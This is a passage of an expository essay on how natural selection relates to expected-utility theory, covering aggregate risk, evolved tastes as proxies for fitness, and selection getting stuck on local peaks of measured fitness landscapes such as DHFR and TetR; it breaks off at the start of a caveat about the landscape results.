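Okasha thinks evolution fits better with theories of choice that give up expected utility. The economist Maurice Allais objected in the 1950s that expected utility theory does not separate two reasons for caution. Someone may prefer $5 for certain to an even chance of $9 or $1 because extra dollars matter less to her the more she has, or because she dislikes risk itself.

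Okasha finds the same distinction in evolution. An animal might do better with 5 units of food for certain than with an even chance of 9 or 1 because each extra unit adds fewer offspring than the last. But even if every unit adds one offspring, the certain option does better when the risk is aggregate, meaning that all the animals that gamble in a generation get the same result. Long-run growth then depends on the geometric mean, which is 5 for the certain option and 3 for the gamble.

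Allais described a pattern of choices that breaks the independence axiom, one of the consistency conditions behind expected utility. The axiom implies that changing an outcome two lotteries share should not change which lottery an agent prefers. Okasha's book presents a model in which a whole population evolves to break this rule. According to Birch, the organisms reverse their preference when both lotteries gain the same payoff, because the two choices involve different kinds of risk.

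A simpler example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. In both choices below, the safe and risky options have the same outcome half the time and differ the other half. The shared outcome is 4 offspring in the first choice and 1 in the second.

| Choice and kind of risk | Option | Offspring (chance ¼) | Offspring (chance ¼) | Offspring (chance ½) | Long-run growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
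| First, aggregate | Safe | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| First, aggregate | Risky | 9 | 1 | 4 | 3.46 |
| Second, idiosyncratic | Safe | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Second, idiosyncratic | Risky | 9 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Selection favours the safe option in the first choice and the risky option in the second. An agent with a utility function *u* over her own offspring could not choose this way. She would take the safe option both times if 2*u*(4) were greater than *u*(9) + *u*(1), and the risky option both times if it were smaller.

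An organism can evolve this pattern only if it responds to some cue that distinguishes aggregate from idiosyncratic risk. Birch reports that Robson and the economist Larry Samuelson suggested people use how much control they have over a risk as the cue. People worry more about epidemics and air accidents, which they can't control, than about driving and diet, which they partly can. Uncontrolled risks tend to be aggregate, so the greater worry could be an evolved response to aggregate risk.

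There is little evidence for this explanation. Okasha cites experiments in which rats broke the independence axiom in broadly the same way as people, which he takes to suggest a common evolutionary origin. But a common origin would not show that aggregate risk was the cause, and he leaves open whether evolution explains the particular violations that economists have found. Birch would like to see experiments on how often animals can influence the kind of risk they face, and how they choose when they can.

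### Offspring relative to the population

Grafen (1999), in *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging*, argues that individuals do maximise an ordinary expected value, provided that biologists count offspring relative to the rest of the population. One offspring in a population of ten is a 10% share, while a thousand offspring in a population of a million are only 0.1%. The quantity to maximise is then

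Σ *p*(*s*) *r*(*s*) / *R*(*s*)

where *R*(*s*) is the average number of offspring in the whole population in state *s*.

In Robson's lottery, suppose that half the population is of each type. The average number of offspring is then 6.75 in a good generation and 2.75 in a bad one. Relative to that average, an A-type's expected number of offspring is ½ × 9/6.75 + ½ × 1/2.75, or about 0.85, and a B-type's is about 1.15. The A-type does worse because it has its 9 offspring when offspring are plentiful and each is a smaller share of the total. An agent who wants the largest expected share therefore has good reason to prefer B.

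The preference for B depends on what others do. If fewer than one organism in seven chooses A, then A has the higher expected relative number. To allow for this, Grafen assumes that whenever two behaviours are genetically possible, every random mixture of them is too. The best mixture here is to choose A one time in seven. Its long-run growth factor is 4.54, slightly higher than the 4.5 for pure B, and in a population of such organisms the two lotteries have the same expected relative number, exactly 1.

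The assumption is essential. If only pure A-types and pure B-types exist, a few A-types among many B-types have an expected relative number of 1.11, but their share almost certainly shrinks in the long run. Grafen calls the assumption untrue but often reasonable.

Okasha describes the same mathematics in another way, which he credits to the biologist John McNamara. Selection maximises a weighted average of offspring in which states that are bad for the population get more weight than their true probability. In the population that chooses A one time in seven, a bad generation gets a weight of about 56%, although its true probability is 50%. Several rivals to expected utility theory also replace probabilities with weights, which is one of Okasha's reasons for connecting them with evolution.

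Grafen concludes that variation in an individual's own number of offspring does not matter in itself. In his example, each generation is wet or dry with equal probability, and offspring suited to one kind of weather die in the other. A parent can divide her effort equally and always have some survivors, or she can toss a coin, put everything into one kind, and lose all her offspring half the time. If many parents with the same genotype toss separate coins, about half of them prepare for each kind of weather, so the genotype does just as well as one that divides every parent's effort. Geometric mean success across generations is therefore a property of the genotype, not of the individuals that have designs and make decisions.

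Curry (2001) uses choice under uncertainty to argue, in *Decision making under uncertainty and the evolution of interdependent preferences*, that natural selection can favour preferences that depend on how others are doing. Okasha explains that Robson's and Curry's results are compatible because they define the prizes in the lotteries differently. Robson treats the prizes as numbers of offspring, and no utility function over those numbers makes the fittest choices maximise expected utility. Curry treats them as numbers of offspring relative to the population average, and then such a function exists.

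Evolution is much less likely to be able to build an animal with such preferences. An animal that cares about its relatives has to recognise them, as long-tailed tits do by their calls. An animal that cared about its relative number of offspring would have to keep track of how everyone else was reproducing. Okasha thinks this is probably impossible for most organisms, and that creatures which care about their own offspring, or about food and sex, may be the best that evolution can do. If he is right, measuring utility by relative payoffs makes evolved behaviour consistent with expected utility maximisation in theory, but real animals may still violate it.

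Birch prefers to describe Robson's lottery as a conflict of interest between a gene and the organisms that carry it. An allele with many bearers is like an investor with shares in every company in an index, who can ignore the bad luck of a single company but not a fall in the whole market. To guard against a crash in one country, the investor might persuade several companies to move abroad, even though moving would cost each of them money. Similarly, an allele that makes its bearers choose B spreads even though each bearer gives up half an offspring on average. Birch admits that the choosing gene is a fiction, since nothing a gene does at the molecular level resembles a choice.

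Grafen sees no such conflict, because an organism that maximises its expected relative number of offspring is doing what spreads its alleles. Birch and Grafen can agree about which type wins, but they differ over whether an organism's interest lies in its number of offspring or its share of the next generation. Grafen's measure predicts evolution better, given his assumption about mixtures, but Birch's is closer to what an animal could plausibly want.

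### Changing the world and changing one's wants

Schulz doubts the role claim more than the ranking claim. In *From fitness to utility*, Sterelny makes the related point that fitness-maximising and utility-maximising models of human behaviour use very similar mathematics but differ in what they maximise and in the mechanisms they assume. Schulz looks for a difference in the concepts themselves and finds it in two phenomena that appear to be mirror images.

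In niche construction, organisms change their environment to suit themselves. Prairie dogs, for example, face large swings in temperature. They could evolve bodies that tolerate the swings or dig tunnels where the temperature is steadier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tougher bodies would give them an average of three offspring and tunnels four, after accounting for the effort of digging. Tunnelling should then spread. Biologists can compare the two figures even though they belong to different environments, because both are expected numbers of offspring.

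The other phenomenon is adaptive preferences, in which people change their wants to suit the world. The traveller described earlier likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least. If she is in Amsterdam, she could go to Cardiff, or she could come to like Amsterdam best. Utility theory cannot be used to work out which would satisfy her more, although evolutionary theory can be used to compare tunnels with tougher bodies. The scale of a utility function is arbitrary, so comparing her old utilities with her new ones has no meaning within utility theory.

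Many philosophers and some economists distrust adaptive preferences, for example when oppressed people come to prefer a life with little freedom. Schulz argues that standard economic theory gives no grounds for approving or condemning such changes in preference. Judging them requires an additional rule for comparing utilities before and after the change. One such rule sets the utility of the worst option at 0 and the best at 1 in both cases. This is plausible only if a person's new favourite matters as much to her as her old favourite did before the change. If utility represents pleasure, measuring pleasure in the brain might provide a common scale instead.

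Fitness doesn't need such a rule because it always represents the same thing, an organism's tendency to leave offspring. Utility may represent expected pleasure in one case and a moral commitment in another. Biologists also need to know how much fitter one trait is than another to predict how fast it will spread, whereas economists often need to know only which option is best. This is a good objection to treating the two concepts as one, but it doesn't apply where preferences stay fixed, as in Robson's lottery.

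Schulz concludes that selection and rational choice lead to the same outcome only if fitness and utility rank the options alike and utilities are comparable across any change in preferences. Selection, which proceeds by small improvements, must also reach the best option overall.

Robson's lottery violates the condition on ranking even if the search is perfect. With every feasible mutation and unlimited time, the population would still settle on organisms that choose B six times out of seven, although each of them would have more offspring on average by choosing A. The problem is different when a population misses a better design because every small step towards it is harmful. In that case, a single large mutation that produced the design could solve the problem.

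## Why organisms pursue proxies and not fitness itself

Animals can behave in ways that raise their fitness without having fitness as a goal. In *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that organisms carry out adaptations, traits that spread because they raised fitness in the past, rather than working out which actions would maximise their fitness. They keep carrying out these adaptations even where the results are now bad. The phrase "adaptation-executers" comes from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides.

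### The taste for sugar and its history

Yudkowsky's main example is taste. Fifty thousand years ago, sugar and fat were scarce and badly needed. In rich countries, calories are now so plentiful that they do harm, and bread lacks nutrients that leaves and nuts used to supply. A scoop of ice cream has more sugar, fat and salt than anything people ate then, and it tastes wonderful. Yudkowsky and Grognor write in *Adaptation Executors* that if taste buds maximised fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

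The taste for sugar exists because of a long series of events in which someone liked sugar, ate an apple and had children. The taste itself is a sensor on the tongue, connected to brain circuits that make a person want more of whatever she has just eaten. Nothing in the sensor or the circuits refers to children. The taste can also affect people today in the opposite way from how it affected the ancestors who passed it on. Yudkowsky imagines a modern person who craves chocolate, gains weight, gets fewer dates and has fewer children.

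A trait can therefore be an adaptation and still lower fitness today. Symons (1990) argues in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* that calling a trait an adaptation makes a claim about its design and its past, namely that it spread because it gave its bearers an advantage over those with alternative traits. Counting the children of people with a sweet tooth today would not settle whether the sweet tooth is an adaptation.

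Altruism is another case in which motives differ from evolutionary effects. In *Did evolution make us psychological egoists?*, Sober (2010) points out that psychologists call behaviour altruistic because of its motive, while biologists call it altruistic if it raises the fitness of others and lowers the actor's own. A mother who feeds her baby purely for the baby's sake is an altruist in the psychological sense but may not be in the biological sense, because feeding the baby raises her own fitness.

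An organism could be both an adaptation-executer and a fitness-maximiser, if one of its adaptations made it search for the actions with the highest expected fitness. The chess computer Deep Blue similarly searched for the moves that led to the best positions by executing instructions. Yudkowsky claims that organisms have other adaptations instead, and this needs an explanation.

### Availability, reliability and efficiency

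Several motives could lead a parent to feed its young. It might want them to thrive, enjoy feeding them, or want descendants and believe that feeding helps. Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson proposed three tests for predicting which motive selection will favour. Some ancestors must have had the motive (availability), it should usually produce the right behaviour (reliability), and it should use little energy (efficiency).

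Sober illustrates the choice with fruit flies, which need humid places. A fly could sense humidity directly or, if dark places tend to be humid, head for the dark. Suppose darkness and humidity go together 90% of the time and a fly's eyes tell dark from bright correctly 95% of the time. Heading for the dark then leads to the right place 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.9, plus 0.05 × 0.1 for cases where two errors cancel out). A humidity sensor as accurate as the eyes would do better, at 95%, but a crude one that was right 75% of the time would do worse. The fly also needs its eyes for other things, so using them to find humid places takes few extra resources. And selection can't favour a humidity sensor, however accurate, if no mutation has ever produced one.

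Sober and Wilson used the tests to argue that parents probably care about their children for the children's sake. A parent who cares only about her own pleasure will help a child only if she believes that helping will make her feel better, and she might lose that belief when the child needs help. If selection had fixed the belief so firmly that no experience could change it, she would be about as reliable as a parent who loves the child for its own sake.

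A desire for fitness itself is useless to an organism that doesn't know what raises fitness, even though the desire would seem reliable because it aims directly at fitness. For most of history, no organism could have had this desire, because nobody had the concept of natural selection until the 19th century, and Hamilton's inclusive fitness dates from 1964.

Even if evolution could produce a desire for fitness itself, selection could still favour a simple taste. Suppose an animal repeatedly chooses between two foods and gains 1 unit of fitness whenever it picks the better one. Taste picks the better food 90% of the time and uses no time or energy. Reasoning about fitness picks it 95% of the time, but the time and energy it takes reduce fitness by 0.1 units per choice. On average, the animal gains 0.9 units per choice by taste and 0.85 by reasoning. If the food supply then changes so that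 taste is right only 40% of the time, while reasoning works as well as before, the animal gains 0.4 units by taste and still gains 0.85 by reasoning.

| Method | Cost per choice | Accuracy before | Net gain before | Accuracy after | Net gain after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | 0 | 90% | 0.90 | 40% | 0.40 |
| Reasoning | 0.1 | 95% | 0.85 | 95% | 0.85 |

Reasoning is always more accurate, but selection favours taste while the food supply stays the same, because the extra accuracy adds only 0.05 units, half of what reasoning uses up. Selection also favours taste when the change is small. If a share *q* of an animal's choices involve the new foods, taste yields 0.9 − 0.5*q* on average, so reasoning does better only once the new foods make up more than a tenth of its choices. By then the ability to reason about fitness may have disappeared from the population and would have to evolve again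 before any animal could benefit from it.

### Tastes that correct for bad judgement

The example assumes that reasoning takes effort. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, show that a taste for food can raise fitness even if reasoning is effortless, as long as it is faulty. Like other economists who work on the question, they describe evolution as a designer that chooses a utility function for an agent. This is shorthand for a process in which people inherit different tastes, and those whose tastes lead them to reproduce the most come to dominate the population.

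In their model, the agent decides once whether to accept an option, such as a meal. If she accepts, she succeeds (survives to reproduce) with probability *p*. If she refuses, she succeeds with probability *q*. She has a noisy signal of each probability and turns both signals into estimates by the same rule. Success has a utility of 1 and failure 0, while the act of accepting has a utility of its own, *y*. She accepts if

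*y* + (her estimate of *p* − her estimate of *q*) > 0

If *y* is 0, she eats only because she thinks that eating will help her reproduce. If *y* is positive, she likes food.

Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the best value of *y* is 0 only if the two options are equally good, on average, in the cases where she judges them to be equal. If she tends to be wrong in those cases, the best *y* cancels the error.

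In one of their examples, *p* can be anything from 0 to 1 and the agent sees it exactly. The true value of *q* is always 1/3, but her signal of it is random noise between 0 and 1, which she treats as accurate. She might therefore refuse a meal that offers a 60% chance of success because her signal for the chance without it is 80%. When she thinks the options are equal, accepting is better by 1/6 on average. The best *y* is 1/3. That much liking for food raises her overall chance of success from 50% to about 52.5%. If she had known the true value of *q*, it would have been 55.6%.

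The strength of a desire therefore need not reflect how much the desired thing contributes to fitness. If people enjoy sex and understand that courtship leads to it, courtship doesn't have to be enjoyable as well. But people can't go more than a few seconds without a strong urge to blink, presumably because their ancestors rarely had good reason not to blink.

The model can also explain why people are more tempted by things they can see. Suppose that people judge the dangers of a hunt fairly well but are poor judges of whether they can safely skip a meal, since a famine may come after many good years. A strong liking for steak would make them hunt when it was too dangerous, and a weak one would make them pass up steak already in front of them. The solution is a moderate liking for steak together with displeasure at leaving a visible steak uneaten. In one numerical example, the best push towards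 accepting an option is 1/8 when it is out of sight and 3/8 when it is in plain view. A utility function of this kind gives people a reason to put the cashews back in the cupboard before dinner, since they are less tempting out of sight.

Fear may follow a similar logic. Suppose each crossing of a snake-infested swamp carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite and is otherwise uneventful. Someone who thinks the swamp is safe and crosses it daily has a 31% chance of dying within a year and may get no warning. A poisonous mushroom that kills 2 in 1,000 people who eat it is more dangerous per encounter, but the other 998 get sick and learn to avoid it. An inborn fear of snakes is therefore more useful than one of mushrooms, and more people are afraid of snakes than of mushrooms.

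All these results depend on the assumption that the agent uses one rule for every signal. Without it, an agent with accurate beliefs who cared only about descendants would be the best design, strictly better than an agent with tastes. Samuelson and Swinkels concede that a single rule is unrealistic, but they think any real brain must use far fewer rules than there are situations. Mutations can easily make people like carrots a little more or less, and selection can then keep whatever works. Building in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body would take many more changes. People could not learn these effects for themselves either, because trial and error is too slow to show which nutrients lead to healthy births.

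The model also leaves out competition. An agent's success in it does not depend on what other agents do, so the model cannot show which tastes would evolve in something like a prisoner's dilemma.

### Combining inherited and local information

Samuelson and Swinkels's agent still makes mistakes, because a taste can only partly make up for bad judgement. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012, preliminary draft) describes conditions under which tastes lead to the best possible choice. Its agent reasons correctly and knows local facts, such as where the food is today, but she doesn't know facts that stayed the same over evolutionary time, such as the value of fatty food. Those facts have shaped her utility function instead.

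Suppose that a squirrel has to decide how many kilos of nuts to store, and that its fitness falls with the square of the distance from the ideal amount. Ancestral winters point to 10 kilos. This autumn's weather, which the squirrel can see, points to 6. If the two kinds of information are equally precise, the best choice is 8. A squirrel that cared only about offspring would store 6, because it knows nothing about past winters. Now add a second term to its utility, a dislike of having more or less than 10 kilos. It then chooses the amount *x* that maximises

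−(*x* − 6)² − (*x* − 10)²

which is 8. The squirrel makes the choice that someone with both kinds of information would make, although it has only one. If the inherited information were three times as precise as its own, the second term would need three times the weight, and the squirrel would store 9.

Rayo and Robson prove that a utility function consisting of offspring plus a term for the action itself produces the best choice in a wide range of cases. The main conditions are that stronger signals always favour doing more, and that doing more of one thing never reduces the benefit of doing more of another. They also show that a utility function counting only offspring is almost never the best for an agent who lacks the inherited information.

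Rayo and Robson consider two alternatives and reject both as unrealistic. One is an agent born with all the inherited information, which could simply maximise offspring. The other is an agent whose utility function specifies the right action for every possible local signal, so that it would not need to reason. Neither would choose any better than the agent with tastes, so the proof does not explain why people have tastes. Rayo and Robson suggest that having them may have been "harmless phylogenetic happenstance", an accident of ancestry that made no difference to fitness among hunter-gatherers.

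Pursuing a proxy is harmless only while the inherited information stays accurate. If winters became so mild that 6 kilos was the right amount, the squirrel would still store 8. Rayo and Robson accept that the mechanism may no longer be the best one in modern conditions, and mention contraception in particular.

### Rewards that move

Both models allow utility to take any value. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, add two physical limits. The strength of pleasure is bounded, so utility has to stay between 0 and 1. An agent may also fail to tell two options apart if their expected utilities are too close.

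Suppose foods vary in value from 0 to 100 and an animal notices only differences in utility of at least 0.05. If its utility rises evenly from 0 to 1 over the whole range, it can't tell apart foods whose values differ by less than 5. If all the foods it meets have values between 40 and 60, it would do better with a utility that rises from 0 to 1 over that narrower range, because it could then detect differences as small as 1. But if it moves somewhere with foods between 70 and 90, they will all have a utility of 1, and it will have no reason to prefer the best. To choose well there, it needs a utility function that rises between 70 and 90 instead.

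In Robson and Samuelson's model, an agent makes a choice, sees the result, and then makes another choice. Both results depend partly on luck. As the agent's errors of perception become very small, the best utility function for each choice becomes a step, with a value of 0 if total fitness is below a threshold and 1 if it is above. Because of luck, the agent can't be sure of reaching the threshold, so she makes the choice that gives her the best chance. The threshold for the second choice rises if the first went well and falls if it went badly.

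This separates decision utility, which guides a choice, from experienced utility, which the person feels afterwards. Robson and Samuelson cite a 1998 study by David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman, who found that people expect to be happier in California although Californians are no happier than anyone else. In the model, the threshold soon rises for someone who moves there and does well.

In one version of the model, the threshold adjusts so completely that the agent's expected utility after her first choice is always 1/2, whatever she chose. If she knew this, she would have no reason to choose well, so agents who mistakenly expect a lasting reward have higher fitness than those who foresee the adjustment.

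The model doesn't explain why people want food more than they want offspring, because it assumes that utility depends on total fitness. But it does imply that an evolved reward may be a poor record of fitness even when it is tied directly to fitness, since the same level of fitness can feel good or bad depending on what came before. The model also treats utility as a chemical process in the brain. If utility is only a way to represent preferences, there is no reason to expect it to have an upper limit.

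### Best available or out of reach

Humans can plan, so they could in principle treat fitness as a goal and everything else as a means. *Thou Art Godshatter* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes such a creature. It would not need hunger, because it would know that animals that starve leave no offspring. It would eat sweets only as long as they helped it to reproduce.

Yudkowsky's main explanation for why humans don't pursue fitness itself is that animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any could plan far ahead. An early animal could not foresee that eating fat in autumn would help it survive the winter and have young the next summer, but it could learn where to find food that tasted good. When the ancestors of humans began to plan, they planned how to get the things they already found rewarding. Replacing these rewards with a single goal, and adding all the knowledge needed to pursue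 it, would have meant rebuilding the brain. Selection can get stuck before making such a change, at a local peak where every small change lowers fitness. Yudkowsky calls the resulting collection of desires "godshatter", meaning the fragments of a single criterion.

The economists argue that tastes are the best design given what brains can know and how much effort thinking takes, so a creature that pursued fitness itself would have done no better in the ancestral environment, and probably worse. Yudkowsky argues that such a creature would have done better, but that evolution didn't produce one because no series of useful steps led to it.

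The two accounts overlap more than this suggests. Yudkowsky also says that early brains could use only short-term desires, and that a planner without modern biology would be bad at maximising its inclusive fitness. Samuelson and Swinkels defend their central assumption partly by saying that it would be hard for mutation and selection to produce the genes for so much built-in knowledge. If a brain with this knowledge would need few resources to run and is merely hard to evolve, their argument supports Yudkowsky's explanation as much as their own.

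A simulation could test which explanation is right. Researchers would start with a population of agents that pursue fitness in a stable environment, and deduct a realistic amount from their payoffs for thinking. They would then add a few agents with tastes. If the agents with tastes spread, tastes are the better design. If they die out, the researchers would also need to study a population that starts with tastes. If fitness-seekers spread when added to that population but never evolve in it through small mutations, the problem is the lack of a path from tastes to fitness-seeking. The result would depend heavily on the size of the deduction. In the food example, reasoning loses to tastes when the deduction is 0.1, but at 0.02 it would win by 0.93 to 0.90, and its absence would then need a historical explanation.

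Evidence from living animals is harder to interpret. Rayo and Robson cite a 1989 experiment in which monkeys that watched a frightened monkey learned to fear snakes much more readily than flowers. This fits the idea that inherited information has the most influence where it is most precise. However, selection would also fine-tune fears and tastes if it could not produce a better goal, so the experiment doesn't favour either explanation. Overeating in modern cities doesn't either, because both explanations predict that tastes will fail when the food supply changes. A more useful test would measure, in conditions like those in which the tastes evolved, whether people who reasoned about the long-term effects of their food on reproduction did better than people who followed their appetites, after accounting for the time and energy spent reasoning.

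The economists' explanation is almost certainly enough for fruit flies, since a fly's brain could not use a concept of fitness. The question is open for humans, because people capable of pursuing inclusive fitness as an explicit goal have existed for only a few generations, too few to tell whether selection would have led them to replace the rest.

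## How selection gets stuck on local peaks

Yudkowsky's explanation of why humans don't pursue fitness itself relies on selection getting stuck before it reaches a better design. Biologists have worried about this since 1932, when Sewall Wright described a fitness landscape. They have only recently begun to measure how often selection gets stuck, mostly in short stretches of bacterial DNA.

### Wright's landscape

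A fitness landscape is a map on which each possible genotype is a place, and the height of that place is the genotype's fitness. Two places are neighbours if a single mutation turns one genotype into the other. (Moran objected to a different landscape, whose height was the mean fitness of a population with given allele frequencies.) A population whose members nearly all have the same genotype occupies one place. If a mutation produces a fitter neighbour, the new genotype may spread until every member has it, moving the population one step uphill.

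A population under selection stops at a local peak, a genotype fitter than all its neighbours. *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes* (Krug and Oros, 2023) quotes Wright's concern that selection "will easily carry the species to the nearest peak" even though innumerable other peaks are higher.

A fitness landscape has far more directions than a map on paper. A sequence of nine DNA letters has 27 neighbours that differ from it by one letter, because each letter can change to any of three others, and a gene of 1,000 letters has 3,000. A peak has to be fitter than all of its neighbours. If each genotype's fitness were random, a nine-letter sequence would have a 1 in 28 chance of being a peak. At the other extreme, if every mutation added or subtracted a fixed amount of fitness regardless of the rest of the genotype, there would be only one peak, and a population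 could reach it by acquiring the helpful mutations in any order.

### Waiting and indirect strategies

In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, the social theorist Jon Elster describes an evolving population as a machine that receives mutations one at a time. It accepts a mutation if the first organism to carry it reproduces more as a result, and otherwise rejects it. Mutations arrive without regard to what the organism needs. Elster compares them to misprints. Breaking a typesetter's glasses will cause more misprints in a book's second edition, but not the ones that would correct the factual errors in the first. Each accepted mutation changes which further mutations would help, and the machine stops when it would reject every mutation it could receive.

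Elster uses three forms of a protein, A, B and C, to show two things the machine cannot do. The fitness values below are invented.

| Case | A | B | C | Possible mutations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.05 | A to B, A to C |
| Indirect strategy | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.05 | A to B, B to C |

In the first case, a population at A would end up fittest by staying there until the mutation to C arose. But if the mutation to B arises first and spreads, no single mutation leads from there to C. The population could reach C only by going back to A, which would lower its fitness. In the second case, the population would have to lose 0.02 in fitness before it could gain 0.07. Selection eliminates B, so C cannot arise from it.

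People can do both. A company that invests gives up money now to have more later, and a patent system slows the spread of each invention so that there will be more of them. Elster suggests that humans may therefore be globally maximising machines. He argues that biologists have no general reason to expect selection to reach a global maximum, but that people's failure to reach one does need explaining. He doesn't deny that selection sometimes reaches a global maximum, or that it produced the human ability to do so.

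Elster's examples show that people can wait and take detours, but they don't show that people usually end up with the best option. Someone can turn down one option for a better one only if she knows about the better one. An engineer looking for the best possible engine cannot list all the candidates, and she may spend her career making small improvements to the last one. Elster cites economists who describe technical progress as mostly a matter of small changes. He replies that human invention still differs from evolution, since no gene duplication could produce a change as large as the one from the horse-drawn carriage to the car. That is a fair point about the size of the steps people can take.

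### What makes a valley

In Elster's second case, there is only one route to C. If C differs from A by two mutations, there are normally two routes, because either mutation could come first, and both must begin with a loss for selection to get stuck. Suppose the fitness values are:

- neither mutation: 1.00
- only the first: 0.98
- only the second: 0.97
- both: 1.05

Each mutation is harmful alone but helpful once the other is present. Geneticists call this reciprocal sign epistasis. "Sign" refers to the change from a negative effect to a positive one, and "reciprocal" means this happens to both mutations. If the second mutation alone had a fitness of 1.01, the population could acquire that one first.

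According to the review *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026), if every mutation has some effect on fitness, a landscape with several peaks must contain reciprocal sign epistasis. But a landscape can have many pairs of mutations that interact this way and still have a single peak, because other mutations may provide another uphill route. In the example, suppose a third mutation has a fitness of 1.01 alone, 1.02 with the first mutation, and 1.03 with both of the others. The population can acquire the third mutation, then the first, then the second, and finally lose the third to reach 1.05, with fitness rising at every step.

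Epistasis also limits the order in which selection can favour mutations. The review describes a 2006 study of five mutations in an *E. coli* gene that helps the bacterium resist antibiotics. The five can occur in 120 orders, but fitness rises at every step in only 18 of them.

### Crossing a valley by chance

Elster left genetic drift out of his machine. In a real population, a harmful mutation occasionally spreads by luck. Servajean and Bitbol (2023), in *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes*, give a standard formula for how often this happens. In a haploid population (one whose members carry a single copy of each gene) of size *N*, one mutant takes over the whole population with probability

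(1 − e^(−2*s*)) / (1 − e^(−2*Ns*))

where *s* is the mutant's fitness relative to the others, minus 1. For the step from A to B in Elster's second case, *s* is −0.02. In a population of 50, the probability is (1 − e^0.04) / (1 − e^2), or about 0.006. A mutation with no effect on fitness would have a probability of 1 in 50, or 0.02, so this small population is not very good at keeping B out. In a population of 1,000, the denominator becomes 1 − e^40, and the probability falls to about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹.

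The formula also shows how much the inability to wait matters. In the first case, a B mutant in a large population has a 3.9% chance of taking over, and a C mutant has a 9.5% chance. If the two mutations are equally common, the population ends up at B about 29% of the time.

Very large populations have another way across, called stochastic tunnelling. B never takes over, but a few organisms carry it at any given time, and one of them may have an offspring with the second mutation. Suppose each mutation happens once in 100 million births. A population of a billion then has about 500 carriers of B at any time. One of them produces a C mutant about every 200,000 generations, and about one in ten of those mutants spreads. The table compares rough average waiting times for the move from A to C.

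| Population size | Main route | Average wait in generations |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | drift | 400 million |
| 1,000 | tunnelling | 2 trillion |
| 1 billion | tunnelling | 2 million |

The population of 1,000 has by far the longest wait, because it is too large for drift to help and too small for tunnelling. Even the shortest wait, 2 million generations, would take about 76 years for bacteria that reproduce every 20 minutes and 50 million years for an animal with a generation time of 25 years.

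Population size also affects the height of the first peak a population reaches. Servajean and Bitbol measured this by starting simulated populations at random genotypes on many model landscapes. Populations of intermediate size often did better than the largest ones, where selection is most effective, because some drift lets a population take routes that pure hill-climbing would rule out.

### A nerve that takes a detour

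The recurrent laryngeal nerve is a well-known candidate for a local peak. It connects the brain to muscles of the larynx. On the left side, it runs down past the throat into the chest, passes under the aorta (the main artery from the heart) and comes back up to the larynx. In a giraffe, this detour is several metres long.

Fish and embryos provide evidence for a historical explanation. In fish, the corresponding nerve branches run almost straight to the gills, passing behind arteries that supply them. A mammal embryo starts with a similar arrangement, but its heart and arteries then move down into the chest and pull the nerve with them. As longer necks evolved, each small extension of the nerve presumably reduced fitness very little, whereas rerouting it would have required a change in how the embryo develops.

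In fewer than one person in a hundred, the right-hand nerve takes a direct route to the larynx and still works. These people usually also have a misplaced artery, because the vessel that would have held the nerve down developed differently. A mutation that shortened the nerve might therefore disturb the circulation, so it is plausible that the long route is a local peak. But nobody has measured the fitness of the alternatives, and the long nerve also supplies the windpipe and gullet on its way.

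### Measured landscapes

Biologists can measure fitness directly for short stretches of DNA. In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023) studied DHFR, an enzyme that *E. coli* needs to grow and that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. They edited nine letters of the gene, which encode three of the enzyme's amino acids, to produce all 262,144 possible variants. They grew the mixed bacteria with a low dose of the antibiotic in six parallel cultures, and calculated fitness for 99.7% of the variants from the change in each variant's share of the population.

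Most of the variants barely functioned. The researchers removed those that had no functioning neighbour. This left a connected landscape of 135,178 variants with 514 peaks, about as many as they would expect if fitness were random. Only 74 peaks were high, with at least 100 times the natural gene's resistance to trimethoprim. Most of the others were less fit than the natural gene.

The team then simulated a million adaptive walks. In each walk, a population started at a random variant and moved from neighbour to neighbour, with fitter neighbours much more likely to take over, until it reached a peak. High peaks were only 14% of the total, yet 76.5% of the walks ended at one. In more detailed simulations, where several mutants could compete at once, 73.1% did.

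The high peaks were easy to find because uphill paths led to them from most of the landscape. Quanta Magazine's *Evolving Bacteria Can Evade Barriers to Peak Fitness* (2023) compares their shape to Mount Fuji rather than the Matterhorn. Almost half of the variants had an uphill path to all 74 high peaks. This is partly because a good enzyme needs one of two chemically similar amino acids at a particular position. Similar DNA sequences encode the two, and 78% of the walks that Papkou and colleagues traced to these peaks began by acquiring one of them.

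Landscapes for gene regulation have been harder to climb. In *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor TetR* (2024), Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner studied a short piece of DNA where the protein TetR binds to switch off nearby genes. They varied eight of its letters and used a fluorescent protein to measure how strongly each variant switched off its gene. Their 2026 paper, *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators*, covers binding sites for the proteins CRP, Fis and IHF. In both studies, a high peak is one that regulates more strongly than a natural binding site.

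| Landscape | Variants | Peaks | High peaks | Walks ending at a high peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DHFR | 135,178 | 514 | 74 | 76.5% |
| TetR | 17,765 | 2,092 | 58 | 20% |
| CRP | 31,975 | 2,154 | 61 | 10% |
| Fis | 43,222 | 2,312 | 172 | 15% |
| IHF | 41,325 | 2,453 | 199 | 13% |

On the four regulatory landscapes, at least 80% of walks got stuck on lower peaks. There are three reasons to treat this figure with caution.

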